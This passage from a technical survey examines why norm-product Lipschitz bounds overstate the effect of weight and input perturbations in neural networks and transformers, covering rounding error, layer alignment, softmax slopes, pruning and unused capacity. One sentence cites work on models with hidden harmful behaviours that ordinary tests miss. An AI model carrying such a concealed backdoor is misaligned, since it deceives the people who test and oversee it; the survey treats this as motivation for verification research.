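In a simpler network, the bound and the measured behaviour did agree. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small feedforward image classifiers to similar accuracy, one with capped norms and a bound of 15.2, the other with ordinary methods and a bound of 7,618.8. They then searched for small image changes that would fool each network. The network with the lower bound needed larger changes, and its accuracy fell more gradually. This comparison covers one pair of networks, each with three layers, so the norm product has little room to grow.

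A small transformer can also combine a low bound with good performance. On a dataset of Shakespeare's plays, a three-layer model with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that the researchers say may not be carefully tuned. They had to let the weight norms rise to about 2 to reach this loss, but this raises the bound far less with six residual connections than it would with 24.

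The *LipsFormer* comparison shows how much a bound can depend on a single constant. The model replaces dot-product attention with attention based on the angle between vectors, which requires dividing each vector by its length. A small constant ε keeps the result from growing without limit when a vector is short. The official code sets ε to zero, which may rule out any finite bound, so Newhouse and colleagues set it to 10^-6. The bound for each attention layer then contains a factor of 1/√ε, or 1,000. Over 12 attention layers, this contributes a factor of 10^36 to the total bound of 10^130, although ordinary vectors may never be short enough for ε to matter. The original design also controls the weight norms only at the start of training, whereas the caps hold throughout.

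The published bounds differ between versions. *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025), a master's thesis submitted in June, gives 4 for the Shakespeare model, 600 for the model with 21% accuracy and 10^274 for the one that matches the baseline. The preprint of July 2025 and its data page, *Lipschitz Bounded Neural Networks* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025), give 2, 10 and 10^264. The accuracies are the same in both versions, which suggests that the calculation changed more than the models did. Even the largest revision, a factor of ten billion, makes no practical difference to a bound this large.

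### Rounding errors inside a transformer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so every operation in a model adds a small rounding error that later layers can amplify. These errors resemble weight perturbations because a rounded matrix product equals the exact product for a slightly different matrix, although the difference varies with the input.

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, prove an upper limit on the relative error in each entry of a transformer's output. If the transformer consists of L identical blocks, the limit grows like

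(1 + 4√d × s × c)^L.

Here d is the length of the token vectors, and c is the condition number of the combined query-key matrix, which is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. The size of the query and key matrices is measured by s, the largest singular value of their product after every entry is replaced by its absolute value. If both matrices are identity matrices, s and c equal 1, and the formula gives a factor of about 10^51 for 40 blocks with vectors of length 20. Budzinskiy and colleagues say they generously overestimated the base of the power in the formula.

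They compared the formula with simulated transformers of that size, each made of 40 copies of one block with random weights. They rounded the intermediate values to various numbers of digits and repeated this for 5,000 sets of random weights. The mean error grew almost exponentially from layer to layer, as the formula predicts. The median error was orders of magnitude lower, and in the final layer most errors were far below the mean.

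A few very large errors can produce this pattern. Suppose 1% of the random blocks double an incoming error and the other 99% leave it unchanged. After 40 copies of the block, the error in the first group has grown by a factor of about 1.1 trillion. The mean error over all the networks is then about 11 billion times the original error, while the median has not grown. Using the same block 40 times makes such extremes more likely, because a block that amplifies errors does so at every layer. A trained model has different weights in each layer, so the experiment does not show how often large errors occur in trained models.

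Budzinskiy and colleagues measure relative error, which may add to the extremes. Relative error divides each entry's error by the entry itself, so an entry close to zero can have a huge relative error even when its absolute error is ordinary. They find a related weakness in LayerNorm, which RMSNorm avoids. When LayerNorm subtracts the mean, the relative error becomes huge for entries close to the mean.

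A second experiment compares the formula with measured growth more directly, by multiplying the combined query-key matrix by a number λ and recording the error in the last layer. In the formula, λ multiplies s, so for large λ the limit grows like λ^10 in a transformer with 10 blocks and like λ^20 in one with 20. The measured error grew roughly in proportion to λ with 10 blocks and to λ² with 20. Doubling the matrix therefore raises the limit by a factor of about 1,000 with 10 blocks and 1 million with 20, but raises the measured error by a factor of only about 2 and 4. As the formula predicts, scaling up the query-key matrix increases the error, and more so in deeper transformers, but the error grows much more slowly than the limit.

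Rare large errors complicate any attempt to replace a worst-case bound with measurements. If one perturbation in 10,000 causes severe damage, a test with 100 random perturbations has about a 1% chance of including one. The average error in such a test will usually look small, but will jump when the sample includes a severe case. These rare errors matter more the more often the model runs. Budzinskiy and colleagues point out that training involves so many passes through the network that errors that are rare in any one pass become fairly frequent overall. They suggest that these errors may contribute to loss spikes, the sudden jumps in loss that sometimes disrupt the training of large models.

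### Upper bounds beside the steepest observed slopes

The slope of a network at a given input is the spectral norm of its *Jacobian*, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The network's true Lipschitz constant is the largest such norm over all possible inputs, so the slope at any one input is a lower bound on it. Researchers can compare this lower bound with the computed upper bound to estimate how loose the upper bound is.

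Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing this constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known method stays fast for all networks as they grow. They also introduced AutoLip, the first general algorithm for bounding the constant of any network that standard software can differentiate. For a plain feedforward network, AutoLip gives the norm product (reviewed in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, 2026). A second algorithm, SeqLip, examines neighbouring layers in pairs and can give much lower bounds.

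Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the norm product with the largest Jacobian norm they could find in real data. Their smallest example is a classifier with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, trained on 45 points. The norm product is 389.1, and the largest Jacobian norm at the training points is 135.8. With only two inputs, they could also check a grid of a million points across the whole region, where the largest norm was 144.2. The upper bound is therefore about 2.7 times the best estimate of the true Lipschitz constant, and the largest norm at the training points is within 6% of that estimate. The network is steepest where its answer switches from one class to another, and these boundaries run close to the training points.

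The ratio is far larger for ResNet50, an image classifier with 50 layers and no attention. Khromov and Singh measured its Jacobian on 200,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. The norm product exceeded the largest value they observed by about 40 orders of magnitude. It was already around 10^27 before training began.

In smaller networks, the norm-product bound and the observed slopes sometimes moved in opposite directions. Among untrained networks with two to five hidden layers, deeper ones had higher bounds but lower observed slopes. After training, both rose with depth, but the bound rose faster. In another experiment, Khromov and Singh added a penalty on the largest observed slope to the training loss. The network performed better on new data, but its bound hardly changed.

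For a vision transformer, they report only the observed slopes, because attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded. The ratio of 10^40 is therefore for a network without attention, and these experiments give no comparable figure for the vision transformer.

### How far a search can raise the lower limit

The largest slope in a sample of data cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant and may be well below it, so Khromov and Singh tried several ways to find steeper points. For ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, they took the 1,000 photographs with the largest slopes, measured by the Jacobian norm, and averaged them in pairs. The slopes at the averaged images were higher overall, but by less than a factor of 2.

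They also used a standard attack that changes an image step by step to make the classifier fail. It raised the largest observed slope in three of six small classifiers, by at most about 4%, and lowered it in the other three. But the attack searches for images that raise the loss, and the network may not be steepest at those images. A search that maximises the slope directly might find larger values.

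Larger samples helped somewhat. A random 50,000 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images gave an average maximum of 220.5 for ResNet18, about 21% below the maximum for the whole collection. With 400,000 images, it was about 6% below. The maximum was still rising slowly as the sample grew, and the full collection is itself a sample of all possible photographs. Khromov and Singh calculate that computing the Jacobian of ResNet50 for all of ImageNet takes almost as much computation as training the network.

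They conclude from these results that the true constant is much closer to the observed slopes than to the norm product, at least for inputs that resemble the data. They call this restricted quantity the effective Lipschitz constant. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) makes a similar case for measuring slopes on data, since a network never receives most of the inputs that a global bound covers. The argument is convincing for ordinary use but weaker when someone chooses the inputs, as Castin and colleagues did when they constructed inputs on which attention's sensitivity grew faster with length than on real text.

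Researchers have closed the gap between upper and lower limits only in special cases. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) studies untrained ReLU networks with random weights. If the layers are wide enough and the biases (constants that each layer adds to its result) are zero, the upper and lower limits both grow as the square root of the number of inputs, so the true constant does too. The proof relies on the weights being random, so it does not apply to trained networks.

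*LipBaB* (2021) computes the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained ReLU network. Such a network is linear within each region where the same units are active, so its Jacobian is constant there. The algorithm bounds every partial derivative over a large set of inputs to get an upper limit on the slope, then splits the set to tighten that limit. This is hard to scale because a network with 200 hidden units has up to 2^200 patterns of active units, or about 10^60. The algorithm can rule out many patterns at once, but large models have far more than 200 units. Transformers are also not linear within regions, because softmax and normalisation are curved.

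The true worst case for a large trained model is usually unknown. If the upper limit is 10^40 times the lower one, it exceeds the true worst case by at most that factor. The actual excess could be smaller, because there may be steep regions that no photograph or search has reached, and the largest observed slope would be the same without them. Weight perturbations present the same problem in a much larger space, since a language model can have billions of weights, while an ImageNet photograph contains about 150,000 numbers. Evans and Tanner's networks with hidden behaviours show that a harmful direction can exist among a model's weights even when ordinary tests find nothing wrong.

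## Why multiplying norms overstates the effect of a change

A matrix stretches some directions more than others, and its spectral norm is the largest of these stretches. A product of norms is therefore exact only if the error points in the most-stretched direction at every layer, which rarely happens in trained networks. Each norm usually overstates the stretch by only a modest factor, but these factors multiply across layers.

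### Alignment between layers

Suppose one layer multiplies its input by the diagonal matrix diag(10, 0.1), which makes the first entry ten times larger and the second ten times smaller. The next layer multiplies by diag(0.1, 10), which does the reverse. Each matrix has a spectral norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100. But the two layers together return every vector unchanged, so the norm of the combined matrix is 1. The product of the norms would be exact if the first layer mapped the input it stretches most to the direction the second layer stretches most, as happens when both matrices are diag(10, 0.1).

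Even mild misalignment makes the norm product far too large in a deep network. If every layer stretches an error by half its norm, the norm product of 24 layers is too large by a factor of 2^24, or 16.8 million. For ResNet50, Khromov and Singh found a norm product about 10^40 times the steepest slope they observed. An average overestimate by a factor of 6.3 at each of the 50 layers is enough to produce that ratio.

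Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much misalignment to expect if the layers' directions were random. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, because the products of their entries are positive about as often as negative and cancel in the sum. A ReLU between the layers can reduce this cancellation by zeroing entries whose products are negative. Even with the most favourable choice of entries, the overlap between the two directions is only about 1/π, or 0.32. If each layer also has one singular value far above the rest, the norm product is too large by a factor of at least π for each pair of neighbouring layers. Five layers have four such pairs, so the factor is at least π^4, or about 97.

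They then trained small networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer and estimated the true Lipschitz constant with a grid search. The pairwise bound in the table comes from their SeqLip algorithm.

| Layers | Norm product | Pairwise bound | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With ten layers, the norm product is about 1,100 times the grid-search value, an average factor of 2 per layer. Pairwise alignment accounts for a factor of about 8. Random directions with one dominant singular value per layer would have given a factor of π^9, or about 30,000, so the trained layers either were much better aligned than random ones or had several large singular values each. The remaining factor of 144 has other causes. For example, SeqLip chooses the most favourable ReLU pattern separately for each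 pair of layers, although a single input has to produce all the patterns.

Training also aligns the layers of language models in some respects. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) computed the Jacobian of each transformer block without its residual connection, and compared the top singular vectors across blocks in more than 30 models. In trained models, different blocks responded most strongly to similar input directions, and their largest outputs also pointed in similar directions. This coupling was absent in untrained models and grew during training. It was strongest between neighbouring layers, and was higher in models with better benchmark scores.

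This coupling makes it unsafe to assume random directions in language models, but it differs from the alignment that a norm product requires. Suppose every block reads the second entry of a vector and adds it to the first. The blocks are perfectly coupled, but none of them reads what the others have written. After 24 blocks, a change of 1 in the second entry has added 24 to the first. The bound allows each block to double the change, which gives 2^24, or about 16.8 million. The slack therefore depends on how much each block's output overlaps with what later blocks read.

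### Signals and errors

A norm product uses the same maximum stretch factor for activations and errors at each layer. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018), Arora, Ge and colleagues measured how differently a network affects the activations it computes from real data and random errors added to those activations.

Their main measure is the *layer cushion*. For a weight matrix W and an activation h, take the ratio

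‖Wh‖ / (‖W‖_F × ‖h‖),

where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The layer cushion is the smallest value of this ratio over the training data. For diag(10, 0.1), the ratio is almost 1 if h is (1, 0) and 0.01 if h is (0, 1). A high cushion means that the layer stretches real activations strongly compared with noise. In a layer with n inputs, random noise becomes smaller relative to the activation whenever the ratio is above 1/√n.

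Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs, one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1. It stretches an activation along the top singular direction by a factor of 10, but it stretches random noise by a factor of only about 1.05, because the noise is spread over all directions. If the noise is 10% as long as the activation before the layer, it is about 1% as long after it.

*Activation contraction* measures how much ReLU shortens the activation vectors. It is the smallest number c such that every vector keeps at least 1/c of its length. If the negative entries hold half of a vector's squared length, ReLU removes that half, so c must be at least √2. Arora and colleagues defined two other measures, one that extends the cushion across several layers and one that tests whether the network responds to noise almost linearly.

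They tested VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on small photographs in ten classes. When they added noise with 10% of the length of a layer's input, the noise rapidly shrank relative to the activations in the layers above. The trained network had much larger layer cushions than a network with random weights, especially from the eighth layer upwards. The other measures differed less. They also trained one copy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on correct labels and another on shuffled labels. The copy trained on correct labels had larger cushions and less activation contraction.

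Arora and colleagues used these measurements to bound test error. On VGG-19, the smallest of the earlier norm-based bounds was about 10^15, and theirs was orders of magnitude lower, though the comparison leaves out some factors that depend on depth and width. The improvement was uneven across layers. Their formula counted about 23,000 effective weights in layer 12, which has 2.4 million weights, but 3.5 million in layer 6, which has only 590,000 weights.

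These results reflect both the slack in the bound, which is how far it exceeds the worst possible error, and the gap between the worst error and a typical one. A proof removes slack when it replaces a product of norms with the measured length of an activation. The decay of random noise comes from the gap between worst and typical errors, because the worst error in the 1,000-input example still grows tenfold. Someone who chose the error would put it along the top direction, where the layer shrinks it no more than it shrinks the signal.

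Real activations can also be less favourable than these image classifiers suggest. Castin and colleagues measured the slow growth of attention's sensitivity with text length in BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights. In the pretrained GPT-2, the sensitivity could grow faster than the square root of text length, probably because the norms of the token vectors after LayerNorm varied with text length.

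### Softmax and ReLU

Softmax is a useful test case because its exact Lipschitz constant is known. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that 1/2 is the smallest constant that holds for all inputs, though many proofs use 1. With two tokens that receive shares p and 1 − p of the attention, the slope is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. With more tokens, the slope approaches 1/2 when two of them receive nearly half each.

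Nair added small random changes to the attention scores that two language models computed on 100 questions from PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The largest ratio of output change to score change was 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B. The constant for this component is therefore nearly reached, even on ordinary text.

Those figures are maxima over all the heads, layers and tokens in the test, and a bound for the whole model multiplies such maxima together. The error would reach that bound only if the softmax in every layer were near its steepest point on the same text and the error arrived in the steepest direction at each layer. The bound for the whole model can therefore be very loose even if the bound for every component is tight, as in the example with the two diagonal matrices, whose separate norms are exact.

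At most tokens softmax can be far less steep. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, show that if the largest share of attention is p₁ and the second largest is p₂, the slope is at most

p₁ × (1 − p₁ + p₂).

This is 0.5 if two tokens split evenly, 0.02 if one token receives 99% and the other 1%, and 0.001 if 1,000 tokens receive equal shares. In ViT-L, a large vision transformer, the formula exceeded the exact slope by only 3.5% on average.

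They use this result to bound the sensitivity of an attention head on a given input. The bound is

‖V‖ × (‖P‖ + 2 × ‖X‖² × ‖A‖ × s),

where V is the value matrix, A the combined query-key matrix, X the matrix of token vectors, P the matrix of attention proportions and s the largest softmax slope for any token. On 5,000 photographs, it was lower than earlier bounds based on norms alone, across all of ViT-L's heads and layers. Concentrated attention makes s small, but it can make ‖P‖ large. If all 196 patches of an image attend to the same patch, ‖P‖ is √196, or 14.

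The softmax slope also limits the effect of weight changes. Yudin and colleagues prove that attention's sensitivity to its query and key matrices is at most a multiple of s. Small changes to these matrices therefore have little effect when every token spreads its attention almost evenly or puts almost all of it on one token. The bound for the value matrix doesn't contain s, so changes to that matrix can still matter.

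A larger change can remove this protection. Reducing the difference between the two scores by 4.6 turns a 99% to 1% split into an even one, where softmax is 25 times as steep.

Yudin and colleagues found evidence that these slopes affect the whole model. They fine-tuned vision transformers with a penalty on the softmax slopes, which considerably lowered the Jacobian norm of almost the entire model on test images. A penalty on the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices hardly changed the average norm. One version of the softmax penalty kept ordinary accuracy at 91% and raised accuracy under a standard attack from 27.5% to 30.3%.

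ReLU also makes the bound looser, because a norm product assumes a slope of 1 everywhere, while the slope is 0 for inactive units. If half the units are inactive and a small error is spread evenly over all of them, ReLU reduces the error's length by a factor of √2. Over 24 layers, these reductions multiply to a factor of 4,096. This factor partly overlaps with the others, since SeqLip's pairwise bound already includes some of the effect of inactive units.

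### Normalisation and cancellation

Normalisation shrinks errors more when the residual stream vector is long, an effect that weight norms alone don't capture. Aubry and colleagues found that token vectors grow roughly exponentially with depth in most of the language models they studied. If the vector becomes four times as long between two layers and an error stays the same length, the error's size relative to the vector falls to a quarter of what it was.

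The later layers can also enlarge the error. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the error's path through these layers as a series of shrinking and amplifying steps, none of which is guaranteed to keep the error's growth factor below 1. The analysis does not establish whether the error grows or shrinks overall in trained models.

Normalisation can also restore part of a lost signal. Suppose the final stream is (4, 3), with length 5, and the first entry supports the right answer. Removing an attention head lowers that entry to 3, a loss of 25%. The stream is now (3, 3), with length 4.24. After each stream is divided by its length, the first entry is 0.8 before the removal and 0.71 after it, a loss of 12%.

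*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds this effect in trained models when one head's output is replaced with its output on different text. Later attention heads and feedforward layers can also offset part of the damage by changing their outputs. The study focuses on the 2% of tokens where each head has the largest direct effect, and the amount of repair varies too much for a single average to describe it well. The results are evidence that errors can cancel, but they don't provide a factor for safely reducing a bound.

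A norm-based proof can't assume that errors cancel, so it uses the triangle inequality to add the lengths of the two errors summed at each residual connection, as if they always pointed the same way. If both errors have length 1 and are perpendicular, their sum has length √2 instead of 2. If the two errors are equally long and perpendicular at all 48 additions in a 24-layer transformer, the growth factor is 2^24 instead of 2^48.

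The triangle inequality also applies when many layers change at once. If changes to 24 layers each cause an output error of length 1, the total error is at most 24, but it is about 4.9 if the errors point in unrelated directions. This difference is slack in the bound only if the model prevents the errors from lining up. Someone who chooses all 24 changes may be able to line the errors up, in which case the difference is part of the gap between the worst case and the typical case.

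### Noise tests on language models

More recent studies have followed errors through language models, and the results are less uniform than those for VGG-19. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) comes closest to the test by Arora and colleagues, adding random noise to the activations of LLaMA-2-7B. Relative to the activations, noise that started at 1% of their length shrank with depth when it was added at a middle or late layer, but grew when it was added at an early layer.

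When the noise was reduced to 0.01% of the activation's length, with the same model, noise direction and starting layer, the behaviour reversed. According to the study, this happens because the model responds almost linearly to very small errors, so amplification accumulates across layers, whereas larger errors engage the model's nonlinear parts. A test with 1% noise can therefore make a model look less sensitive, per unit of change, than it is to smaller errors. A Lipschitz constant has to cover those too, however small they are.

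*Chaos in reason* (2026) reports a different pattern. Small changes to a single token's vector grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. Over the range tested, the error in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to its starting size. This study measured the absolute size of the error, while the LLaMA-2 experiment divided it by the size of the activations, which can also change with depth.

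*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that the change along that vector's direction shrank exponentially in later layers. This alone doesn't rule out an error that has moved into other directions. The angle between the altered and original streams also shrank, which is better evidence of recovery, but the angle could also shrink because the stream grew while the error stayed the same size.

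*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) uses "noise stability" in a second sense, to mean the average product of a model's outputs on an input and on a copy of that input with noise in every position. This measure describes how simple a function the model has learned. It does not track an error from layer to layer, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the findings on layer cushion.

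### What a local bound removes

A bound for a particular text can replace worst-case values with measurements of the activation lengths, the softmax slopes, which units are active, and the size of the residual stream at each normalisation. For very small weight changes, this removes the slack due to those worst-case values. Larger changes can alter the measured quantities themselves, so the proof must allow for a range of values, which makes the bound somewhat looser.

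Misalignment still loosens the bound if the proof multiplies a separate norm for each layer, even when it computes every norm exactly for that text. The two diagonal matrices are linear and behave the same on every input, yet multiplying their norms gives 100, while the norm of their product is 1. Cancellation also loosens the bound if the proof bounds the residual branches separately. Taking the norm of the whole model's Jacobian avoids both problems, because combining the matrices first keeps track of directions. The result is exact for an infinitesimal change at one input, but it does not bound the effect of a larger change.

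Evans and Tanner provide some evidence of how much a measured constant helps. They derived a formula for the smallest change to one layer that produces a chosen network output. For a single input, the size of this change is the required change in the layer's output divided by the length of the layer's input. The formula requires that the later layers can be inverted near that point. When they calculated their margin-based guarantee with a Lipschitz constant estimated on the trained network, it was of the same order of magnitude as this smallest change. This suggests that the margin formula itself adds little slack and that most of the slack comes from how the constant is calculated. However, an estimated constant may be lower than the true one, in which case the result is not a guarantee.

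## Unused capacity: weight changes that barely affect behaviour

A change to a layer's weights has no effect on the model's output if it acts only on directions that never occur in the layer's inputs, or if it changes the layer's outputs only in directions that have no effect on later layers. These input and output directions are unused capacity. A weight matrix can have large norms and full rank (it maps no direction to zero) and still leave most directions unused, because its norms and rank don't depend on the data or the later layers.

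Suppose a layer's weight matrix is the 1,000 × 1,000 identity. On all the data of interest, only the first 100 inputs are ever non-zero, and the next layer uses only the first 50 outputs. Only the 50 × 100 weights connecting these inputs to these outputs matter, which is 5,000 out of a million. Setting the last 950 diagonal entries to zero therefore leaves the network's output on this data unchanged. Yet this is a relative perturbation of 97% in the Frobenius norm, and its spectral norm is 1, so the one-layer bound ‖ΔW‖ × ‖x‖ allows an error as large as the input.

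Unused directions do not reduce the effect of the worst perturbation of a given size, because that perturbation lies entirely within the 5,000 weights that matter. A random perturbation has only 0.5% of its squared length in those weights. Unused capacity therefore mostly widens the gap between worst-case and typical effects, but it can also make the bound looser. If the weight from the last input to the first output were 10 instead of 0, the layer's spectral norm would rise from 1 to about 10, and every norm product that includes the layer would grow by the same factor. The layer would still not lengthen any real input. A proof can leave out that factor of 10 only if it shows that the last input stays at zero when earlier layers change.

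*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) derives how many weights each unused direction frees. The gradient of an output with respect to one weight is that weight's input times the output's sensitivity to the unit the weight feeds. If either factor is zero on all the data, the weight is free, meaning that small changes to it have no effect. Each missing input direction frees one weight per output of the layer, and each ignored output direction frees one weight per input. In the example, the missing inputs free 900,000 weights and the ignored outputs free 950,000. Since 855,000 weights belong to both groups, 5,000 of the 1,000,000 weights are not free.

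Real activations are rarely exactly zero in any direction, so this freedom is a matter of degree. If the inputs along one direction have a root mean square of 0.01, changing a weight on that direction by 1 typically changes the layer's output by only 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues also find free directions in weight space when two ReLU units are always active on the same inputs, and when two attention heads always attend to the same tokens. In the attention case, part of one head's computation can move to the other without changing the sum of their outputs.

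### Counting the directions in use

In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024) measure how many directions a trained layer uses. They record the layer's inputs and outputs on real data and sort the directions in each by how much of the data's squared length lies along them. They keep the top directions, remove the part of the weight matrix outside them, and call the rank of what remains the *utilised rank*. They choose how many directions to keep by searching for the smallest number that lowers accuracy by at most about 0.1 points.

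They also bound the squared error in the layer's output by

(1 − e_T) × ‖Y‖² + (1 − e_S) × ‖X‖² × ‖W‖²,

where X and Y are the recorded inputs and outputs, and e_S and e_T are the shares of their squared length that the kept directions retain. In one layer of the image classifier VGG11, 200 of 1,024 input directions retained 80% of the squared length, and accuracy did not fall. The second term of the bound still allows an error of 0.2 × ‖X‖² × ‖W‖², because the norm of W includes the directions that the data hardly use.

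In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the layers' ordinary rank averages 94% of the available dimensions, but their utilised rank averages 35%. For the larger ViT-L/16, the figures are 81% and 20%, and a reduced version with a quarter of the weights has the same accuracy, 79.5%. Smaller models have less unused capacity; for example, DeiT-Tiny's utilised rank is 86%.

These accuracies were measured after the reduced model was fine-tuned. ViT-B/16 has about 50 layers, so two losses of 0.1 points per layer could add up to 10 points before fine-tuning. Some of the removed directions may therefore have mattered a little, and fine-tuning may have adjusted the remaining weights to compensate.

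Utilised rank also depends on the data. Garg and colleagues found that the share of dimensions a network used was 10 to 20 percentage points higher when it learned to sort photographs into 100 classes instead of 10. A ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet used 35% of its dimensions, but one with frozen weights from broader pretraining used 69%.

Estimates of how many dimensions a language model's activations use vary with the sample. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) collected 10 million activation vectors of each type from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs, and about 90% for feedforward outputs and the residual stream. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) used 200 prompts on models with 2,048 and 4,096 dimensions, and found almost no variation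 beyond the first 50 to 140. If each prompt supplied one vector, the sample could span at most 200 dimensions, however many the model uses. The two studies also define rank differently, but the larger sample is a much better guide to which directions go unused.

A component's share of the norm is a poor guide to whether the model needs it. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) rebuilt small transformers using only the largest singular components of each matrix's change during training. The top 50 components per matrix held about 88% of the change's squared Frobenius norm, but accuracy stayed at chance until 80 to 100 were included. When comparing attention heads, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore scales each direction of a head's matrix by how much the activations vary along it.

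### Removing weights and layers

Pruning sets weights to zero. If a matrix's entries follow a normal distribution, removing the half with the smallest magnitudes is a relative perturbation of about 27% in the Frobenius norm. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as robust to the removal of 50% to 60% of their weights in one step, without retraining. Beyond that, the result depends heavily on the pruning method. The table gives the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of LLaMA-2-7B on Wikipedia text. The unpruned model scores 5.47.

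| Weights removed | Smallest weights first | Wanda | SparseGPT | ETAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50,000 | 77 | 28 | 11 |
| 80% | 110,000 | 2,226 | 119 | 14 |
| 90% | 48,000 | 6,477 | 1,369 | 21 |

Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input before choosing which weights to remove. When 70% of the weights are removed, accounting for inputs in this way makes perplexity about 650 times lower than removing the smallest weights does. Randrianantenaina and colleagues' method, ETAPS, removes weights in 32 stages and trains a small share of the remaining weights between stages. At 90% removal, its perplexity is 21 with this training and 463 without it. A tenth of the weights can therefore model text fairly well after adjustment, but this doesn't show that the other nine tenths were unused. Even with the training, average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 60.2%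 to 49.2% at 70% removal and to 38.8% at 90%.

Removing whole layers has little effect on multiple-choice accuracy up to a threshold, beyond which accuracy collapses. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, link this threshold to the depth at which the right answer first scores highest. Using provisional logits computed after every layer, they found that this happens at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, but only at layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The layers after that point, about 40% of the depth in Llama and 17% in Qwen, could mostly be removed with little effect. When earlier layers were removed too, the right answer never scored highest. Across models and tasks, the depth of this transition had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of layers that could be removed before accuracy collapsed.

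Other tasks need some of those layers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then fine-tuned them. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that require written solutions or summaries. After full fine-tuning on school mathematics questions, the pruned Llama model solved 51.5% of new ones, down from 79.3% before pruning, and the pruned Mistral-7B solved 11.3%, down from 46.1%.

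The same study also removed single layers without retraining. Some removals sharply reduced scores in mathematics and programming but hardly affected summaries, so those layers would have seemed unnecessary if only summaries had been tested. Without certain middle layers, Llama more often got the first token of the answer wrong on sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6.

### Changing the weights without changing the function

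Some weight changes leave a transformer's output the same for every input. An attention head applies its value matrix V and then its output matrix O, so its output depends on these matrices only through their product VO. For any invertible matrix S, we can replace V with VS and O with S⁻¹O, and the head computes the same function.

If V and O are both the 2 × 2 identity and S is diag(10, 0.1), the new matrices are the misaligned pair from the earlier example, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10). The norm product rises from 1 to 100, and a more extreme S can raise it without limit. The norm product therefore depends on both the function and how the weights represent it.

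The query and key matrices can similarly be replaced without changing the function. For grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key head and one value head, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that these two kinds of replacement are the only ones that preserve the function, under conditions such as full rank. Position encoding can restrict the choice of replacements. Many models rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that only rotations compatible with this encoding then preserve the function. For heads with 128 entries, that leaves 64 free angles for queries and keys, compared with 8,128 for values and outputs. Rescaling weights around a normalisation layer only approximately preserves the function, so *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) leaves it out of its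 list of exact symmetries.

Exact symmetries make up a tiny share of the weight space. The value and output matrices have 128² = 16,384 free directions per value head. Llama 3 8B has 8 value heads in each of 32 layers, which gives about 4.2 million free directions, or 0.05% of its weight count. Exact symmetries therefore cannot explain why pruning can remove half the weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) distinguishes these global symmetries from degeneracies that exist only near particular weights or for particular data. Pruning must rely mostly on the second kind.

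### Volume and the local learning coefficient

Sometimes either of two weights can change alone without affecting the loss, but changing both raises it. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² has a minimum at (0, 0). Either weight can move any distance from there without raising the loss, as long as the other stays at zero. All the second derivatives at (0, 0) are zero, so we would classify both weights as unused if we counted flat directions from those derivatives.

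Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can give the same function, measures volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For the first loss, this region is a disc of area πε. For the second, restricted to weights between −1 and 1, it is a cross with area

4√ε × (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of 0.0003 and the cross has an area of 0.22. Reducing ε to 0.000001 shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the cross by a factor of only 7.

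In general, for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1).

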